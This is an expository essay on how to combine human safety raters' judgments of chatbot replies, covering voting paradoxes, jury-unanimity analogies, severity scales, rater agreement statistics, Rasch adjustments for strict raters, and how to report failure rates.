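Another of List and Pettit's examples matches the sedative panel exactly. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and each doubts a different condition. Two of the three employees therefore accept each condition, but nobody supports the purchase.

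### Why no voting rule avoids it

List and Pettit prove that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They set three conditions for a rule that turns individual judgments into a group judgment:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of forms, as long as each rater's own form is logically sound.
- **Anonymity:** swapping forms between raters makes no difference to the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group settles every question in the same way, using only the answers to that question.

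The group's answers must also be complete (a yes or no to every question), consistent (never both to the same question) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from its other answers). No rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

Their proof uses "and", but it also works for "or". Suppose Rater 1 finds only dangerous advice, Rater 2 finds only harassment, and Rater 3 passes the reply. Three statements now have exactly two supporters each: "there is no dangerous advice", "there is no harassment" and "the reply fails". Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with equal support must receive equal treatment, so the panel accepts all three or rejects all three. If it accepts them, it fails a reply in which it found neither problem. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept their opposites, so it passes a reply in which it found both. The argument doesn't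 depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold doesn't help. With an even number of raters, a tied vote on a single statement causes a contradiction.

Every way to resolve the inconsistency gives up one of the requirements. The evaluator can take the panel's votes on the types first and derive the verdict from them, which gives up systematicity. This is consistent, but the sedative reply would then pass even though every rater failed it. The evaluator could instead keep the verdict and overturn one of the votes on type, but can't tell which one to overturn just from knowing that some failure is present.

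If a lead reviewer's form counts as the panel's, the panel gives up anonymity, the condition that all raters' votes count equally. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which the lead reviewer decides only when the votes conflict.

The panel could also give up completeness and leave some questions open. With *k* yes-or-no questions, a group never contradicts itself if it accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it. At least one rater must then have given all the accepted answers, and that rater's form is consistent. The sedative panel has four questions (three types and the verdict), so it needs more than 75% support, which means all three raters. It would record "fail" and leave every type undecided. With the twelve AILuminate types and the verdict, the same rule would require unanimity from any panel of up to 13 raters.

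List and Pettit warn that a group with such a high threshold could rarely act. That is less of a problem for a safety panel that still has a clear verdict. "Undecided" also describes the sedative reply better than "absent".

The remaining option is to give up universal domain and rely on the raters to disagree in a manageable way. Majority voting works for an odd number of raters if they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer "yes" are all at one end. The majority's answers then match the middle rater's. Raters who differ only in strictness can be lined up this way: a lenient rater might name dangerous advice, a stricter one might add the false claim, and the strictest might add harassment. The sedative panel can't be, because whoever is in the middle would be the only one to answer "yes" for the type they named. Majority voting can therefore handle raters with different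 thresholds but can break down when they look for different things.

### How often would random answers leave the table empty?

Suppose three raters each pick one of *k* types at random. The second rater avoids the first rater's choice with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, and the third avoids both with probability (*k* − 2)/*k*. The chance that no two match, and so that no type has a majority, is:

P(no match) = (k − 1)(k − 2) / k²

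| Types on the list | Chance of no majority type |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 0.80 |

A long list of failure types can therefore leave the table without majority labels even if the raters are no more confused than before. If raters choose at random among five types, the chance of no majority rises from 48% with three raters to 71% with five, because a majority then takes three matching choices instead of two.

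Real panels usually match more often than this because the raters are responding to the same words. They also use some types more than others. If the types have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that three independent choices all differ is 1 − 3Σp² + 2Σp³. With three types chosen 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, that chance is 14%, compared with 22% if all three were equally common. An evaluator should calculate the baseline from the panel's own shares, as Fleiss' kappa does.

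Raters can also match less often than chance if each looks for a different kind of failure, as the three psychiatrists might. A rate of empty rows well above the baseline is a sign of this specialization.

The formula assumes that each rater chooses one type. If each of the three raters had to tick two of the three types, at least one type would always have a majority, because six ticks spread over three types must give at least one type two or more. A table that lists a majority type for every output therefore doesn't prove that the raters agreed.

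### Five rules for combining types

In a hypothetical batch of 30 failing replies, all three raters name only harassment on 12. The other 18 receive the same three-way split as the sedative reply. The table applies five common rules to these forms.

| Rule | Sedative reply | Harassment | Dangerous advice | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for each type | No type | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Any rater's type counts | All three types | 30 | 18 | 18 |
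| Most common primary type | Three-way tie | 12, plus ties | Ties only | Ties only |
| Merge advice and false claims | Merged type | 12 | 18 merged | (merged) |
| Report the distribution | One third each | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Harassment is the largest category under four of the rules and the second largest under merging. The number of harassment cases ranges from 12 to 30 depending on the rule, even though the raters' answers are the same.

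**A majority vote on each failure type** removes isolated mistakes. If each rater independently flags a type by mistake 5% of the time, at least two of the three will do so on only 0.7% of outputs. But the vote also discards real failures that only one rater noticed. If each rater independently overlooks a real failure 30% of the time, the majority misses it 22% of the time.

The contradiction may also arise only because blanks are counted as rejections. In the second pass over the sedative reply, at least two raters supported each of the three types, so a majority vote confirms them all. The contradiction would return if the raters explicitly rejected one another's types.

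**Any rater's type counts.** With the same 30% chance of overlooking a failure, three raters would all miss it less than 3% of the time. The drawback is that false flags accumulate. If each of *n* raters wrongly flags a type with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly assigning a given failure type to a safe output, the chance that at least one rater does so is 14% with three raters and 40% with ten. A developer who doubled the panel could therefore see more failures without any change in the chatbot. With three raters and twelve types at the same 5% rate, about 84% of safe outputs would receive at least one false type. These rates rise more slowly if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

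A test with automated judges shows how much the voting rule can affect results, though for the verdict and not the failure type. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on Korean safety risks, with two language models judging the responses. In the part of the benchmark on culture-specific risks, the average failure rate was 30.9% if either judge's flag counted and 13.8% if both had to agree. More than half of the flagged responses were therefore flagged by only one judge.

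Kim and colleagues chose the "either" rule because the judges missed different things. When a comment belittled protesting delivery workers, one judge passed it because it contained no actionable instructions, and the other failed it as condescending. A human panel whose members specialize in this way has a similar reason to keep every flag, at least for further checking.

They also call the ranking of the models highly stable across rules. The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same, but on the general half of the benchmark, the rankings under "either" and "both" had a correlation of only 0.69, so models in between could change places.

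Labeling each output with its most common primary type gives it at most one type, which keeps the table simple but requires a way to break ties. If the evaluator picks the tied type that comes first alphabetically, all 18 split replies are labeled dangerous advice.

Overlapping types can also split the vote. Suppose seven raters judge a reply with medical content, and three choose harassment, two dangerous advice and two a false claim. Harassment wins, although four of the seven objected mainly to the medical content. The vote drops secondary types, so the results might show no mockery even if a chatbot mocks users in every dangerous reply.

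Combining dangerous advice with false claims gives the sedative reply a majority type, which the evaluator might call "bad medical information". That is reasonable if the two definitions overlap. But the evaluator could equally combine harassment with false claims as "mistreating the user", or dangerous advice with harassment as "harming the user". Each combined type would have a two-to-one majority, so the result depends on which pair the evaluator combines.

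Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument* describes how a group's answer can depend on how the question is divided for voting. Suppose majorities reject each of A, B, C and D but accept "A or B" and "C or D". If the group must decide whether both combinations hold, it will say no if it votes on the four parts and yes if it votes on the two combinations.

The best protection against merging categories to suit the results is to fix the broader categories before rating begins. The *KSAFE-MM* taxonomy, for instance, groups its eleven categories into three domains, so an evaluator who adopts it in full has little room to invent other groupings later. But if the broadest category covers every failure, the panel will agree unanimously on a type that adds nothing to the verdict.

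An evaluator reporting the distribution of votes would record that one third of the panel chose each type for the sedative reply. Each reply adds a total of one to the batch counts, so they sum to 30. This rule keeps minority views and needs no tie-breaker.

The share of raters who marked a failure type doesn't show whether the reply has that failure. With three raters, a share of one third might come from the only person who noticed the failure or the only person who misread the reply.

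For most panels, the best starting point is the number of explicit yes and no answers for each failure type. The evaluator can call a type confirmed if a majority accepts it and disputed if only a minority does, and count blanks separately. A developer looking for dangerous failures can also review the disputed types without counting every one as a finding.

### Should the panel vote on the verdict or the reasons?

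If there is a correct verdict on whether an output passes or fails, the evaluator can ask which vote is more likely to reach it. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if the members of an odd-sized group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

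In Bovens and Rabinowicz's example, a university grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The department can vote directly on tenure or vote separately on each requirement. Bovens and Rabinowicz's results also apply to safety panels, because passing an output means finding it free of every failure type.

The table applies their model to three raters and two possible failure types, where each rater has a 70% chance of being right about each type. In a vote on types, the output fails if at least one type gets a majority.

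| What the output contains | Correct verdict from a vote on types | Correct verdict from a vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 61% | 49% |
| One failure | 83% | 89% |
| Both failures | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the verdict catches more failing outputs than voting on each failure type, partly because raters can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A rater might miss the dangerous advice in a reply, wrongly see harassment, and still correctly fail it. But on a clean output, wrongly seeing either type of failure is enough to make the rater's verdict wrong.

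Which vote is more accurate depends on how common the failures are. If each failure appears independently in 10% of outputs, voting on the failure types gives the correct verdict 66% of the time, and voting on the verdict does so 56% of the time. If each appears in 80% of outputs, the figures are 90% and 93%. This fits Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that voting on the reasons is usually more reliable, but voting on the conclusion can do better when the group is small, the voters are less accurate, and the requirements are rarely met.

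If the panel must also be right for the right reasons, voting on the types is always better in their model. Whenever a majority of raters gets both types right, a majority also gets each type right. The reverse doesn't hold, because different raters can make up the two majorities. In the example, the panel is right for the right reasons 61% of the time if it votes on the types and 49% if it votes on the verdict.

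A rater who judges each failure type with accuracy *p* is right about both with probability *p*², which is below one half when *p* is below about 71%. If raters are between 50% and 71% accurate, then as the panel grows, the chance that separate votes give the right answer on both types approaches one, while the chance that most individual raters are right about both approaches zero.

Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open the effect of adding more questions, but the same arithmetic suggests that a long taxonomy makes the verdict vote more likely to reject safe outputs. With twelve types and raters who are 95% accurate on each, three raters would correctly pass a clean output about 92% of the time by voting on the types and 56% by voting on the verdict. When exactly one failure is present, they would catch it more than 99% of the time with either method.

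These figures assume that every type is equally easy to judge and that errors are independent. But an ambiguous sentence can mislead the whole panel, and a rater who reads the reply as sarcasm may get two types wrong as a result. The model is also of little use where raters disagree about values and no answer is correct.

Voting on failure types can tempt raters to vote strategically. A rater who fails the reply for harassment might expect the others to disagree, and tick dangerous advice as well to make sure the reply fails. But a vote on failure types also gives a developer something specific to challenge, an advantage that Bovens and Rabinowicz credit to Pettit's work on democracy. A safety panel can collect votes on the verdict and on the failure types on the same form. When the two results conflict, as on the sedative reply, the evaluator should look at the output again before trusting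 either.

### What must a jury agree on?

Criminal courts have long had to decide when a shared verdict is enough. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the defendant had been driving the car of a man who had been strangled. Prosecutors argued that the defendant had either planned the killing or killed the man during a robbery. Either would be first-degree murder under Arizona law. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to agree on whether he was guilty, but didn't require them to agree on which theory was true. They convicted him, and he was sentenced to death.

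The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Souter's opinion, which three other justices joined in full, held that the issue was what the jury had to agree on unanimously. Jurors don't have to agree on the means of committing a crime. In an older case, for example, the Court had allowed a single murder charge that alleged both shooting and drowning. Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote, relying on the long tradition of treating first-degree murder this way.

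Souter's opinion also set limits. A state could not convict someone of an offense called "Crime" because some jurors found embezzlement and others found littering. If any of several states of mind is enough for an offense, it must be reasonable to regard them as equally blameworthy.

By that standard, a single "unsafe" verdict is easier to defend when the two failure types are both dangerous medical advice than when one is dangerous advice and the other is rudeness. In the second pass, the sedative panel scored the advice 5 for severity and the mockery 1 or 2. If the raters agree only that something is wrong, the evaluator should not report agreement on a serious failure.

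The opinion is also relevant to merging failure types. A lower court had proposed that jurors need not agree on which act took place if the acts belonged to the same "conceptual grouping". For a law on stolen vehicles, it put receiving, concealing and storing in one group and bartering, selling and disposing in another. Souter objected that all six could equally count as trafficking, and that nothing determined how broad the groups should be. The dissenters wanted juries to specify which of a statute's listed alternatives they had found. Souter replied that this would require separate findings even on whether a killing was "wilful", "deliberate" or "premeditated". A safety taxonomy with very fine divisions would create a similar burden.

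The Court reached a different result in *Richardson v. United States* (1999, reproduced by FindLaw). Eddie Richardson, the leader of a Chicago gang, was charged with running a continuing criminal enterprise, which requires a "continuing series" of drug violations. The trial judge told the jurors that they had to agree that he had committed at least three violations, but did not have to agree on which three. The Court held, six to three, that jurors had to agree on the particular violations.

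The Court had to decide whether each violation was an element, which the jury must find unanimously, or only a means of satisfying an element. Justice Breyer's majority opinion in *Richardson* relied on the wording of the law, legal tradition and the risk of unfairness. The drug laws had about 90 numbered sections, covering offenses of very different seriousness. If jurors didn't have to agree on specific violations, a guilty verdict could hide wide disagreement about what the defendant had done. They might also skip the details and conclude that "where there is smoke there must be fire."

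That warning applies well to a broad safety criterion. If three raters each vaguely sense that a chatbot's reply is bad and are asked only for a verdict, they have little reason to find the sentence that breaks a rule. An evaluator can borrow the distinction between elements and means by deciding in advance which failure types need their own finding. Two kinds of insult might be means of committing harassment, while harassment and dangerous advice would be separate elements.

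The comparison with juries has limits. Jury rules protect defendants from unfair punishment, and a chatbot has no claim to that protection, so a developer may reasonably withdraw a reply on evidence that would not support a conviction. Jurors also have to reconstruct a past event from evidence, while raters can see the whole output and may disagree only about how to classify it. Finally, both opinions rely on legal tradition, and safety taxonomies are too new to have a comparable history.

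Unlike a jury, which decides one case, a safety panel may judge thousands of outputs and use the pattern of failures to guide repairs. The verdict forms in *Schad* listed only guilty of first-degree murder, guilty of second-degree murder and not guilty, so they couldn't show whether the jurors had disagreed about the theory.

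## How should severity ratings be combined?

On their first forms, the three raters of the sedative reply gave severity scores of 5, 2 and 4. The mean is 3.67, the median is 4 and the maximum is 5. None of these is a panel rating of any one failure, because each rater scored a different failure. The median is Rater 3's score and the maximum is Rater 1's, so each is one person's opinion of one failure.

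The scores become comparable once every rater has judged every type that anyone named. The second pass gave these results:

| Type | Scores | Raters who found it | Middle score among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 5, absent, 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 |
| Harassment | 2, 2, 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| False claim | 3, absent, 4 | 2 of 3 | Between 3 and 4 |

The evaluator should leave "absent" out of the average. Counting it as 0 gives dangerous advice a mean of 3.33, which suggests moderately bad advice, although no rater judged it that way. Leaving it out gives 5 but hides Rater 2's dissent, so the evaluator should always report how many raters gave a score alongside the mean. Without that number, readers could also misread a drop in the mean. If Rater 2 later accepted that the advice was real and scored it 2, the mean would fall from 5 to 4, even though all the raters would now agree that the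 reply contained dangerous advice.

If a reply needs a single severity score, the most defensible choice is usually the score of its worst failure type, which is 5 here. Adding the scores would rank three failures at level 2 above one at level 5. This score can still understate the severity of the reply when failures reinforce each other, as when the false claim about doctors makes the user more likely to take the dose. An evaluator who cares about such combinations should ask raters for a separate overall score.

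### What an ordered scale allows

On an ordered scale, a score of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) used five levels of harm: none, minor and negligible, noticeable but manageable, significant and long-lasting, and severe with potentially irreversible consequences. The step from 4 to 5 looks much bigger than the step from 1 to 2.

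A mean treats the steps between severity levels as equal. Niu, Bradley and colleagues write in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that evidence rarely supports this assumption when raters score from a rubric. An invented example shows how much it can matter. Chatbot A has ten failures, all at level 3, while chatbot B has eight at level 2 and two at level 5.

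| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 | All steps on the scale are equal |
| Median | 3 | 2 | The extremes don't matter |
| Maximum | 3 | 5 | The highest score is not a mistake |
| Share at 4 or above | 0% | 20% | Level 4 marks a real boundary, and raters place it alike |

Chatbot A is worse by mean severity. If the evaluator renumbers the top level as 10, which preserves the order of the levels, Chatbot B's mean rises to 3.6 and the ranking reverses. No such renumbering changes the ranking by median or by the share at level 4 or above.

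An evaluator who wants a mean can make the step sizes explicit by assigning points to each severity level. If the five levels are worth 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 points, Chatbot A averages 10 points and Chatbot B averages 22.4. These point values are a value judgment, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

The median discounts a single outlying score, whether it is careless or perceptive. If two raters give a reply 2 and a pharmacist who recognizes a lethal dose gives it 5, the median is 2. Averaging the two middle scores, as is usual with an even number of raters, again assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so it is better to report both.

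Using the highest rating preserves the pharmacist's warning, but it also preserves ratings that are too high by mistake. The highest rating also tends to rise as more raters are added, much as false flags accumulate when a failure type is counted if any rater chooses it. It is therefore more useful for choosing which outputs to review than for measuring how severe they are.

The share at or above a threshold suits a developer who has to act on serious failures, but the ranking can depend on the threshold. At 3 or above, Chatbot A's share is 100% and Chatbot B's is 20%, but at 4 or above, Chatbot B's share is higher. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold before seeing the data. Raters may also differ in how strict they are at the threshold. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* reports, from a simulation and an analysis of real ratings, that raters' strictness at particular levels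 of a scale affected pass–fail decisions. A rater who uses most of the scale like everyone else but hesitates to give a 4 would lower the count of serious failures.

### Severity, likelihood and certainty

A rater might give the sedative reply a 3 because the user will probably follow the advice and feel ill, or because the user will probably ignore the advice but could die if they followed it. Raters who merge severity with likelihood can therefore give the same score while picturing very different outcomes.

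Van Doren and Ford told raters to consider each response's potential real-world impact, but this doesn't specify how to score a remote chance of a disaster. A clearer instruction would ask raters to score the harm that would follow if the user acted on the reply, and to score the likelihood of that harm separately. Raters may still conflate the two, though. For each of the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health responses, average severity and likelihood scores differed by at most 0.05.

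In software security, analysts using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) answer separate questions about how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. A published formula combines the answers into a score from 0 to 10. If two analysts reach different scores, they can trace the difference to a particular question. FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, cautions users against treating the basic score as a measure of risk, because it leaves out the chance that anyone will attack a particular system.

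Hospitals often grade medication errors by what happened to the patient, using a nine-category index. The lowest category covers circumstances that could cause an error, and the highest covers a patient's death. A safety panel usually has no outcome to grade, so its severity scores are predictions that depend on assumptions about the user, such as whether the person in pain has other medicines in the house.

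Certainty that a reply is harmful is also different from severity. A rater may be sure that a mild insult is harmful but unsure whether an ambiguous reply describes a recipe or a poison. Some datasets with ordered safety levels grade certainty, so their results are weak evidence of how well people agree on severity.

### How closely do raters agree?

Van Doren and Ford had 17 trained annotators rate 2,904 responses from four AI models. The annotators didn't know which model had written a response, and nobody rated responses to their own prompts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799 overall but varied widely between models.

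| Model | Share of responses rated harmful | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 |

For Claude Sonnet 3.5, more than half of the disagreements were about whether a harmless response was a complete refusal. Van Doren and Ford think this explains its low alpha. A lack of harmful responses could also contribute, since alpha falls when nearly all ratings are the same. However, GPT-4o also had few harmful responses, and it had the highest alpha. Pixtral 12B is more directly relevant to severity, because more than 20% of its disagreements were between levels of serious harm at the top of the scale.

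The overall figure of 0.799 covers every response, including the many that raters considered harmless, so it mixes agreement on *whether* a response is harmful with agreement on *how* harmful it is. If two raters agreed perfectly on which 70 of 100 responses were harmless, then scored the other 30 at random from 2 to 5, their alpha would be about 0.78 using squared distances between scores, even though they had no agreement on severity beyond the verdict. A panel should therefore calculate severity agreement only among shared failures, separately for each failure type. Experts can disagree widely on severity, as the psychiatrists did, with an alpha close to zero.

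*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) presents *AIMS*, a dataset of prompts chosen because they were hard for automated classifiers to judge. Six students labelled each prompt "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" or "Completely Harmful". These labels measure the student's certainty, not the severity of the harm. Among 945 pairs of labels on 225 prompts, disagreements clustered between neighbouring levels.

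Raters who choose adjacent levels can still disagree on the verdict, as when one chooses "Uncertain Safe" and the other "Uncertain Harmful". After Ferrao and colleagues merged the four levels into safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, more than a fifth of the pairs disagreed on the verdict. A severity panel would have the same problem if its threshold fell between two commonly chosen scores.

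*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests and responses into five safety levels by combining the answers of three automated judges. Responses that all three judges called unsafe went to the top level, and disputed ones went to intermediate levels. Three people then compared pairs of items and said which was riskier or called it a tie.

| Pair | Tie | Higher level judged riskier | Lower level judged riskier |
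|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 67.6% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| One level apart | 22.4% | 61.8% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 14.0% | 80.2% | 5.8% |

Reversals became rarer as the gap between levels grew, so the levels do carry information about risk. But people still saw a difference in nearly a third of the pairs from the same level. This is unsurprising if the levels mostly reflect how many judges objected, since three judges can agree that both an insult and bomb-making instructions are unsafe. The three people appear to have judged separate sets of pairs, so the 67.6% tie rate may also reflect differences in how readily each of them called a tie.

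### Adjusting for strict raters

Some raters give higher severity scores than others to almost everything. If one chatbot's replies go to strict raters and another's to lenient ones, the first chatbot will look worse even if the replies are equally bad. Researchers in educational testing handle the same problem with essay markers by using a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each marker's strictness separately from the quality of the essays.

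For a severity scale, the model can take this form:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ + ρ − τₖ

- Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ is the odds that a rater gives the score *k* instead of the score just below it.
- θ is the severity of the output.
- δ is how hard it is to get a high score on this particular question.
- ρ is the rater's strictness.
- τₖ is the threshold for moving up to the score *k*.

The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the model doesn't assume equal steps. (Papers that measure quality subtract ρ, because their strict raters give lower scores.)

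Suppose the other terms cancel out for the step from 3 to 4. A rater of average strictness (ρ = 0) is then equally likely to give either score. If the choice is between those two scores, a strict rater (ρ = 1) has a 73% chance of giving a 4, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lenient rater (ρ = −1) has a 27% chance. If the strict rater gives one reply a 4 and the lenient rater gives another reply a 4, the model's severity estimate is higher for the second reply.

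The model can estimate strictness only if raters score some of the same outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that the data are too weakly linked if one group of raters scores outputs that nobody else scores. High scores from that group could mean that the raters are strict or that the outputs are bad. A panel that divides its work should therefore give some outputs to every group.

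Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings of news summaries. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. By average score, T5 ranked first among the AI systems, and the best system trained on human feedback ranked third. After adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the other AI systems and above the human-written summaries. An unusually strict rater, who also favoured the middle of the scale, had scored one of those two systems.

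The change in ranking is less certain than it looks because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, and they could not estimate a single model covering all the sources. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

Niu and colleagues used the same method on DICES. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), the part with 350 conversations contains 36,400 sets of safety ratings after the removal of 19 raters with quality problems. Niu and colleagues report that the model revealed differences in strictness and problems with the rating scale that conventional agreement statistics may miss. The crowd raters said whether they saw various safety problems, so their strictness is a readiness to see a problem, not a tendency to call it severe. (A separate set of expert labels covers the degree of harm.)

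These crowd raters all judged the same conversations, so no conversation had a stricter panel than another. A standard Rasch model would therefore rank the conversations exactly as their total scores do. Its adjustment for rater strictness changes rankings only when different outputs go to different raters. When every rater has rated every output, the model is mainly useful for diagnosing problems with raters or with the scale.

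### Is a strict standard a bias?

If a pharmacist on the panel gives a 5 to every reply with careless dosing advice while the other raters give a 3, the model estimates that the pharmacist is strict and discounts those scores. It would do the same even if the pharmacist were right about the danger and the others were wrong, because the ratings contain no information about who is right.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, arguing that models of this family force everyone's perceptions onto a single scale and treat real differences in viewpoint as error. Their method doesn't assume a common scale. For each score from 0 to 4, it takes the AI-generated images that a group gave that score and calculates the share that were unsafe according to a chosen reference. If the group's scores follow the reference,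 this share should rise with each step.

The groups whose scores followed the reference least closely were Latinx and East Asian when the reference was trained raters using written guidelines, and Black when it was the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive. A group whose scores fit poorly may simply disagree with the standard the evaluator chose.

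Defenders of Rasch models reply that the models don't require raters to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters with different levels of strictness *should* give different answers to the same comment. Each rater does need to be consistent, so that the strictness estimate summarizes their individual style. High agreement may only mean that raters share a bias. Linacre, in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, adds that pressing judges to agree reduces their independence and makes the measurement less valid. He would investigate a rating that contradicts the rest rather than automatically reject it.

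Adjusting for strictness doesn't require raters to conform, since the pharmacist can go on giving 5s and the original scores are kept. But it leaves open whose standard the adjusted score represents. The same question arose when educators and practitioners on an exam board had to set a standard for health-care candidates. According to Rasch Measurement Transactions (2003), adjusting for strictness would not remove "legitimate definitional differences" between them. On a safety panel, zero strictness usually means the average of whoever took part, so replacing one lenient rater with a second pharmacist would move the zero point.

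The adjustment is therefore reasonable for comparing chatbots whose replies went to different raters, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular reply is dangerous, because the pharmacist's reason matters more there than the panel's average. An evaluator can also check whether a rater is stricter on all replies or only on some. A rater who scores everything about a point higher probably uses the numbers differently. If only the dosing replies get higher scores, the rater may know something the others don't or may be reading the rule differently. A single strictness value would not distinguish these two patterns.

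### One scale for all types, or one for each?

The sedative reply's 5 for dangerous advice and 2 for harassment are comparable only if the numbers mean the same thing for both types. A shared scale such as Van Doren and Ford's is meant to ensure this by defining each level by its consequences, whatever the cause. An evaluator can then use the scale to find the worst failure in a reply or compare the severity of different categories.

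Using one scale for every failure type loses detail. Mockery rarely has irreversible consequences, so most harassment might receive a 1 or a 2, and a passing jibe would score about the same as a sustained attempt to humiliate the user. A scale written for harassment could separate them by using all five levels. But a 5 on that scale might be less serious than a 3 for dangerous advice, so taking the highest score across types would no longer make sense.

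Raters may also be able to make more distinctions for some types than for others. In *Measuring Hate Speech*, a collection of 50,070 social media comments, people answered ten questions about each comment, nine of them with five possible answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe how many answer levels remained after researchers merged some to make the human measurement scale work better:

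| Question | Levels kept |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, respect | 5 |
| Insult, attack or defend | 4 |
| Humiliate | 3 |
| Status, dehumanize, violence, genocide | 2 |

The tenth question, on whether the comment was hate speech, went from three answers to two. For the question on genocide, the thresholds between the five original answers were out of order. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", for example, should take a more hateful comment than moving up to "agree". When thresholds are out of order, at least one answer is not the most likely choice for any comment, so it adds little as a separate level.

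Agreement statistics can miss this fault. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same questions to nine AI models, the thresholds for the violence question were out of order even though alpha was 0.758. The models agreed, but the five answer options did not form five usable steps. A human panel could likewise agree well on a severity scale whose middle levels mean very little.

Rasch models offer a partial compromise. Niu and colleagues describe one version with the same thresholds for every question and another with separate thresholds for each. With separate thresholds, the step from 4 to 5 can be larger for dangerous advice than for harassment, while both remain on one scale. The second version still assumes that the questions measure a single underlying property, which is plausible for insults and dehumanizing language in a hate speech study but less so for mockery and medical error.

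For most panels, a shared scale with examples for each type is the better choice. Level 3 might have one example of harassment and one of dangerous advice, which the evaluator considers about equally bad. To check that they are, the evaluator can use paired comparisons, as in SafeAtlas-VL, and ask raters which is worse when a harassing reply and a reply with dangerous advice both scored 3. If raters nearly always choose the dangerous advice, the two scores are not equivalent, and the evaluator needs new examples before comparing severity across types.

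## Should the report give a summary figure or an itemised account?

How much detail to report from a panel's results depends on the decision the reader has to make. A manager deciding whether to approve or delay a chatbot's release mostly needs to know how often it fails, while an engineer repairing it needs to know what it did wrong.

| Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Release or buy the chatbot | The share of outputs that failed, with an interval |
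| Repair the chatbot | Failure types and the passages the raters relied on |
| Apply a legal or policy threshold | Type and severity for the same output |
| Repeat or check the evaluation | The rater-level record, the form and the instructions |

A threshold often depends on both the type of failure and its severity. Suppose a hospital will tolerate an occasional rude reply but no dangerous advice at level 4 or above. If the report counted dangerous advice and failures at level 4 or above separately, the hospital could not tell whether any reply belonged to both counts.

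### What a single figure does well

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's top-level grade for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a system. MLCommons compares the percentage of responses that violate its standard with the percentage for a reference system.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
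| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

A total is also more stable than its parts because it uses more data. The official AILuminate test has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each hazard. If a chatbot gives a violating response to 1% of prompts, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points either way for the whole test and 0.6 for a single hazard. An improvement of half a percentage point would be detectable in the total but could easily be chance for a single hazard.

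The total is also useful when a panel disagrees about failure types, because it counts each failed output once, whatever type the raters assign. Raters A and B both failed 40 of their 100 outputs, and that number stays the same if someone rewrites the definition of a false claim.

But using more prompts doesn't remove every kind of error. Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by AILuminate's automated evaluator are the largest source of error, and the resulting error band can span several grades.

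Comparing grades over time also requires care because the reference rate can change. MLCommons sets this rate at the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot that violates the standard 1.2% of the time earns a "Good" when the reference rate is 1%, but a "Fair" if the rate later falls to 0.6%. Users of the standard may also leave out sexual content or specialized advice where those hazards don't matter, so two totals may cover different hazards. Printing the raw percentage and the list of hazards beside the grade would deal with both problems.

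A safety report should print the failure rate, because even a simple pass rate can mislead when nearly every output passes. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) The failure rates are therefore about 2.2% and 0.8%, so the newer model failed nearly three times as often.

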